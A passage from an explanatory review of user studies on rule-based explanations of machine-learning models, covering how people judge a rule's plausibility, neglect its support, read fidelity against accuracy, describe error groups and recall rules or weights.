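A rule can be easy to apply and still unconvincing, such as a rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018), which gives this example, calls a model comprehensible if people make few mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and plausible if people are likely to accept it.

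Crowdworkers saw pairs of rules and were asked which of the two was more plausible. In one pair, one rule was about a mushroom's smell and the other had four conditions about its gills, stalk, ring and spores. The two rules in a pair usually had similar precision and support, but participants did not see these statistics.

The table gives the correlation between a rule's length and people's preference for it. The correlation can range from −1 to 1, and a positive value means people tended to prefer the longer rule.

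| Subject of the rules | Judgements | Correlation | Correlation among people who passed a test on "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous mushrooms | 250 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Quality of life in cities | 184 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Traffic accidents | 408 | 0.05 | – |
| Film ratings | 160 | −0.01 | – |

People found longer rules more plausible than shorter ones for mushrooms and cities, and had no significant preference for the other two subjects.

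The last column shows results from a test of whether people prefer longer rules because they misread "and". In "he invited friends and colleagues", a guest can be either a friend or a colleague. Someone who reads a rule this way will think that each extra condition makes it apply to more cases, when it can only narrow the rule. Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with extra test questions that people could pass only if they understood that all the conditions must hold. The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but not for mushrooms. The share of people who failed the entry quiz also rose, from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms, so those who remained may have been more careful in other ways too.

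Another reason may be that one convincing condition is enough, and a longer rule has more chances to include one. Other participants rated how relevant individual conditions or features seemed, and people tended to prefer the rule whose highest-rated condition or feature had the higher rating (correlations of 0.31 for cities and 0.27 for mushrooms). Superfluous conditions, like some of those in the JANUS audit, could therefore make a rule more convincing without making it better.

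People do sometimes prefer shorter explanations. In *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025), participants compared explanations of why a program had chosen a meeting time. They preferred explanations that cited two people's wishes to those that cited three, and the preference was much stronger over those that cited four. The results may differ from the crowdworkers' because these explanations justified a single decision, whereas the crowdworkers were judging general claims about mushrooms or cities.

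Readers may also want to know why a rule holds. In a study of loan decisions, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), 12 participants found rules useful and easy to understand, but 12 complained that the rules came without reasoning. The survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that rule-based explanations often made people rely more on a model's predictions, even when the predictions were wrong.

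### Readers who see precision but neglect support

Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the film comparisons with figures beside each rule. Participants saw how many films matched the rule, how many of those it predicted correctly, and the resulting precision. In one pair, both rules predicted a bad rating:

| Conditions | Films matched | Correct | Precision | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
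| In English | 995 | 518 | 52% | 49% to 55% |
| In English and released in 2010 | 55 | 29 | 53% | 40% to 65% |

This report adds the intervals, which participants did not see. The intervals show that the second rule's precision could easily be ten points lower or higher, so its one-point lead is meaningless.

When people saw the figures, they tended to prefer the rule with higher precision (a correlation of 0.24), but their preferences had no significant correlation with support (−0.08). When they didn't see the figures, neither precision nor support was related to their preferences. Fürnkranz and colleagues connect these results to insensitivity to sample size, a bias in which people tend to trust estimates from small samples as much as those from large ones.

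This is the most direct evidence that readers neglect support, but it comes from only 160 judgements about one topic. An experiment this small could have missed a weak preference for support. If the more precise rule in a pair also tended to match fewer films, a preference for precision could have hidden a preference for support.

### Why a behaviour rule needs two figures

*RuleMatrix* (Ming, Qu and Bertini, 2018) describes a tool that summarises a classifier's behaviour as an ordered list of rules. The tool shows the rules in a grid, with a row for each rule and a column for each feature. Beside each rule, the tool shows the rule's fidelity on the examples it covers, and a bar showing how many of the model's predictions for those examples were right or wrong.

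A reader needs both fidelity and accuracy to tell whether the rule describes the model well and whether the model's predictions are correct. Suppose that, according to a rule, the model predicts diabetes for a group of 100 patients. If the model does so for 95 of them, the rule's fidelity is 95%. If 40 of the model's predictions for the group are wrong, the model's accuracy there is 60%. The rule then describes the model well, but the model does badly on these patients. If fidelity were 60% and accuracy 95%, the rule would describe the model badly even though the model did well.

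In both cases, the rule itself would give the correct diagnosis between 55% and 65% of the time. A doctor who saw only this figure wouldn't know whether to distrust the model or the rule.

Ming and colleagues used the tool on a neural network that predicted diabetes. The 22 rules had an overall fidelity of 91%, and the network was 79% accurate on its training data. They then removed patients whose results clearly indicated whether they had diabetes. Among the 62 who remained, accuracy was only 56%, and many of the errors were diabetic patients whom the network had labelled healthy. Adding 31 extra training examples from this group raised average accuracy on the test set from 72.4% to 75.5%, which means about six more of the 192 patients were classified correctly. They did not compare this with adding randomly chosen examples.

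Nine people, most of them graduate students in computer science, then tested the tool with a list of 20 rules, each with one to three conditions. All had 20 minutes of instruction and practice. For each type of question, they gave between 16 and 18 correct answers out of 18. They gave 17 correct answers to each of the questions about which rule had the largest support, which rule represented the model most reliably, and where the model was most likely to be wrong.

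People can therefore find a rule's support on a screen when asked. In the film experiment, participants weren't asked about support and had to decide for themselves that it mattered. Correctly identifying the rule with the largest support doesn't show that a reader will trust a rule less when its support is small.

Participants made few mistakes. On one type of question, all the wrong answers came from misreading expressions such as "29 < x" as "x < 29". One participant also struggled to understand that all of a rule's conditions had to hold, a difficulty Fürnkranz and colleagues had tested for.

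### Guessing the rule from a group of errors

Some tools produce a group of similar images on which a model often fails, and a person has to write the if-part of the rule by working out what the images have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether the resulting error rules are true.

Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups of images and described where they thought a model that detects objects in photographs did badly, such as on "broccoli on pizza". Some groups came from two tools, Domino and PlaneSpot, and others were random samples of the model's errors, included as a baseline. The students didn't know where a group came from.

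The researchers then looked for up to 40 photographs that matched each description, whether or not the model had failed on them, and found enough to test 136 of the 180 descriptions. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 points lower than on photographs of the same object in general.

| Source of the images | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
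| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |
| All | 51% |

Only Domino was significantly better than random errors. Even with Domino, more than a quarter of the descriptions were wrong, and an engineer who acted on a wrong one would have collected data for a problem that didn't exist.

Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images on display were correct 60% of the time, about the same as all the descriptions based on the two tools (61%). The tools favour errors, so they can pick an unrepresentative part of a real group. Suppose a model misses 30% of all trains and also 30% of the trains in 200 snowy photographs. A tool could select 20 of the 60 snowy photographs in which the model missed the train. A reader would see only failures and blame the snow. Checking the model's results on every photograph that meets the condition "snow" would reveal the mistake. Several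 students asked to see more images for similar reasons.

Readers also disagreed about what they saw. Three students described each group, and for the groups from the two tools, all three descriptions were equivalent only 25% of the time and all different 30% of the time. Giving readers a ready-made description doesn't fully solve this, since participants in the failure-prediction study apparently took a phrase about sociology to include questions about morality.

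### Rules that people have to remember

People who use a model every day will often have to recall its rules without seeing them. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 340 people to predict a neural network's output for wines or mushrooms. The explanation was a decision tree, a list of feature weights, or both. The tree gave people rules to follow one question at a time.

Weights helped most with wine, where the features had fairly steady effects, and rules helped most with mushrooms, where their effects varied more. But participants predicted less accurately when they had to recall the rules than when they could read them, while recalling weights didn't reduce their accuracy. To use a tree from memory, people have to remember thresholds and the order of the questions. An unordered list of two or three error rules might be easier to remember, but the experiment didn't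 test one.

In *Incremental XAI*, Bo, Hao and Lim (2024) tried to make explanations easier to remember by teaching a general case and then the changes needed for exceptions. They used weights to explain a model that estimated house prices. For houses with less than 2,500 square feet of living area, each extra 1,000 square feet added $95,000 to the estimated price. For larger houses, people had to remember to add another $120,000. Other participants saw two separate sets of weights, a single set for all houses, or a new set for each house.

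The 160 participants, who had passed a screening test that 336 others failed, then predicted the model's prices without seeing an explanation. Participants who had learned the single set made the largest errors, $270,000 on average, compared with about $173,000 for the other three groups. They were about as fast as those who had learned the general case and its changes. These two groups averaged 47 seconds per prediction, while the other two averaged 56.

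The evidence on memory is weaker. The groups didn't differ significantly in how well they remembered most of the weights. People did recall one weight, the constant added to every estimate, better with the incremental method than with a single set or a new set for each house. But they didn't recall it significantly better than with two separate sets, so the main advantage over separate sets was speed.

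A similar approach might suit error rules. A teacher could start with Rule A, that the invented model is often wrong on "how many" questions, and then add that it is wrong even more often when the answer is above 2. Users would need to remember one extra condition instead of a second complete rule.

### How much people handled and which figures they used

People who had time to concentrate applied sets of up to ten lines without a significant loss of accuracy. With a visual tool, they could navigate 20 rules of up to three conditions each. Participants in the anchor user study worked with only one or two rules at a time. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues on explanations made of visual concepts. People were most accurate with eight or fewer concepts, the largest share preferred fewer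 than 16, and the suggested upper limit was 32.

These results don't support a strict limit of two conditions per rule, though they give good reasons to avoid unfamiliar concepts. They also don't show that people could use lists as long as the 100-rule ones for GPT-2's features, because Ming and colleagues consider their display validated only for fewer than 60 rules and 20 features.

Precision is the only figure printed beside rules that clearly changed people's judgements without a prompt. Fidelity had little visible influence in the bail-trust study, where all the summaries had a fidelity above 97% and trust depended on which features they mentioned. Support seems to be the figure that readers need the most help using. Designers could combine it with precision into a range, so that the rule about English-language films from 2010 comes with "40% to 65%" instead of "53%" and a separate count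 of 55 films. The experiments didn't test such ranges, but even readers who would ignore a separate count would see that the estimate is uncertain.
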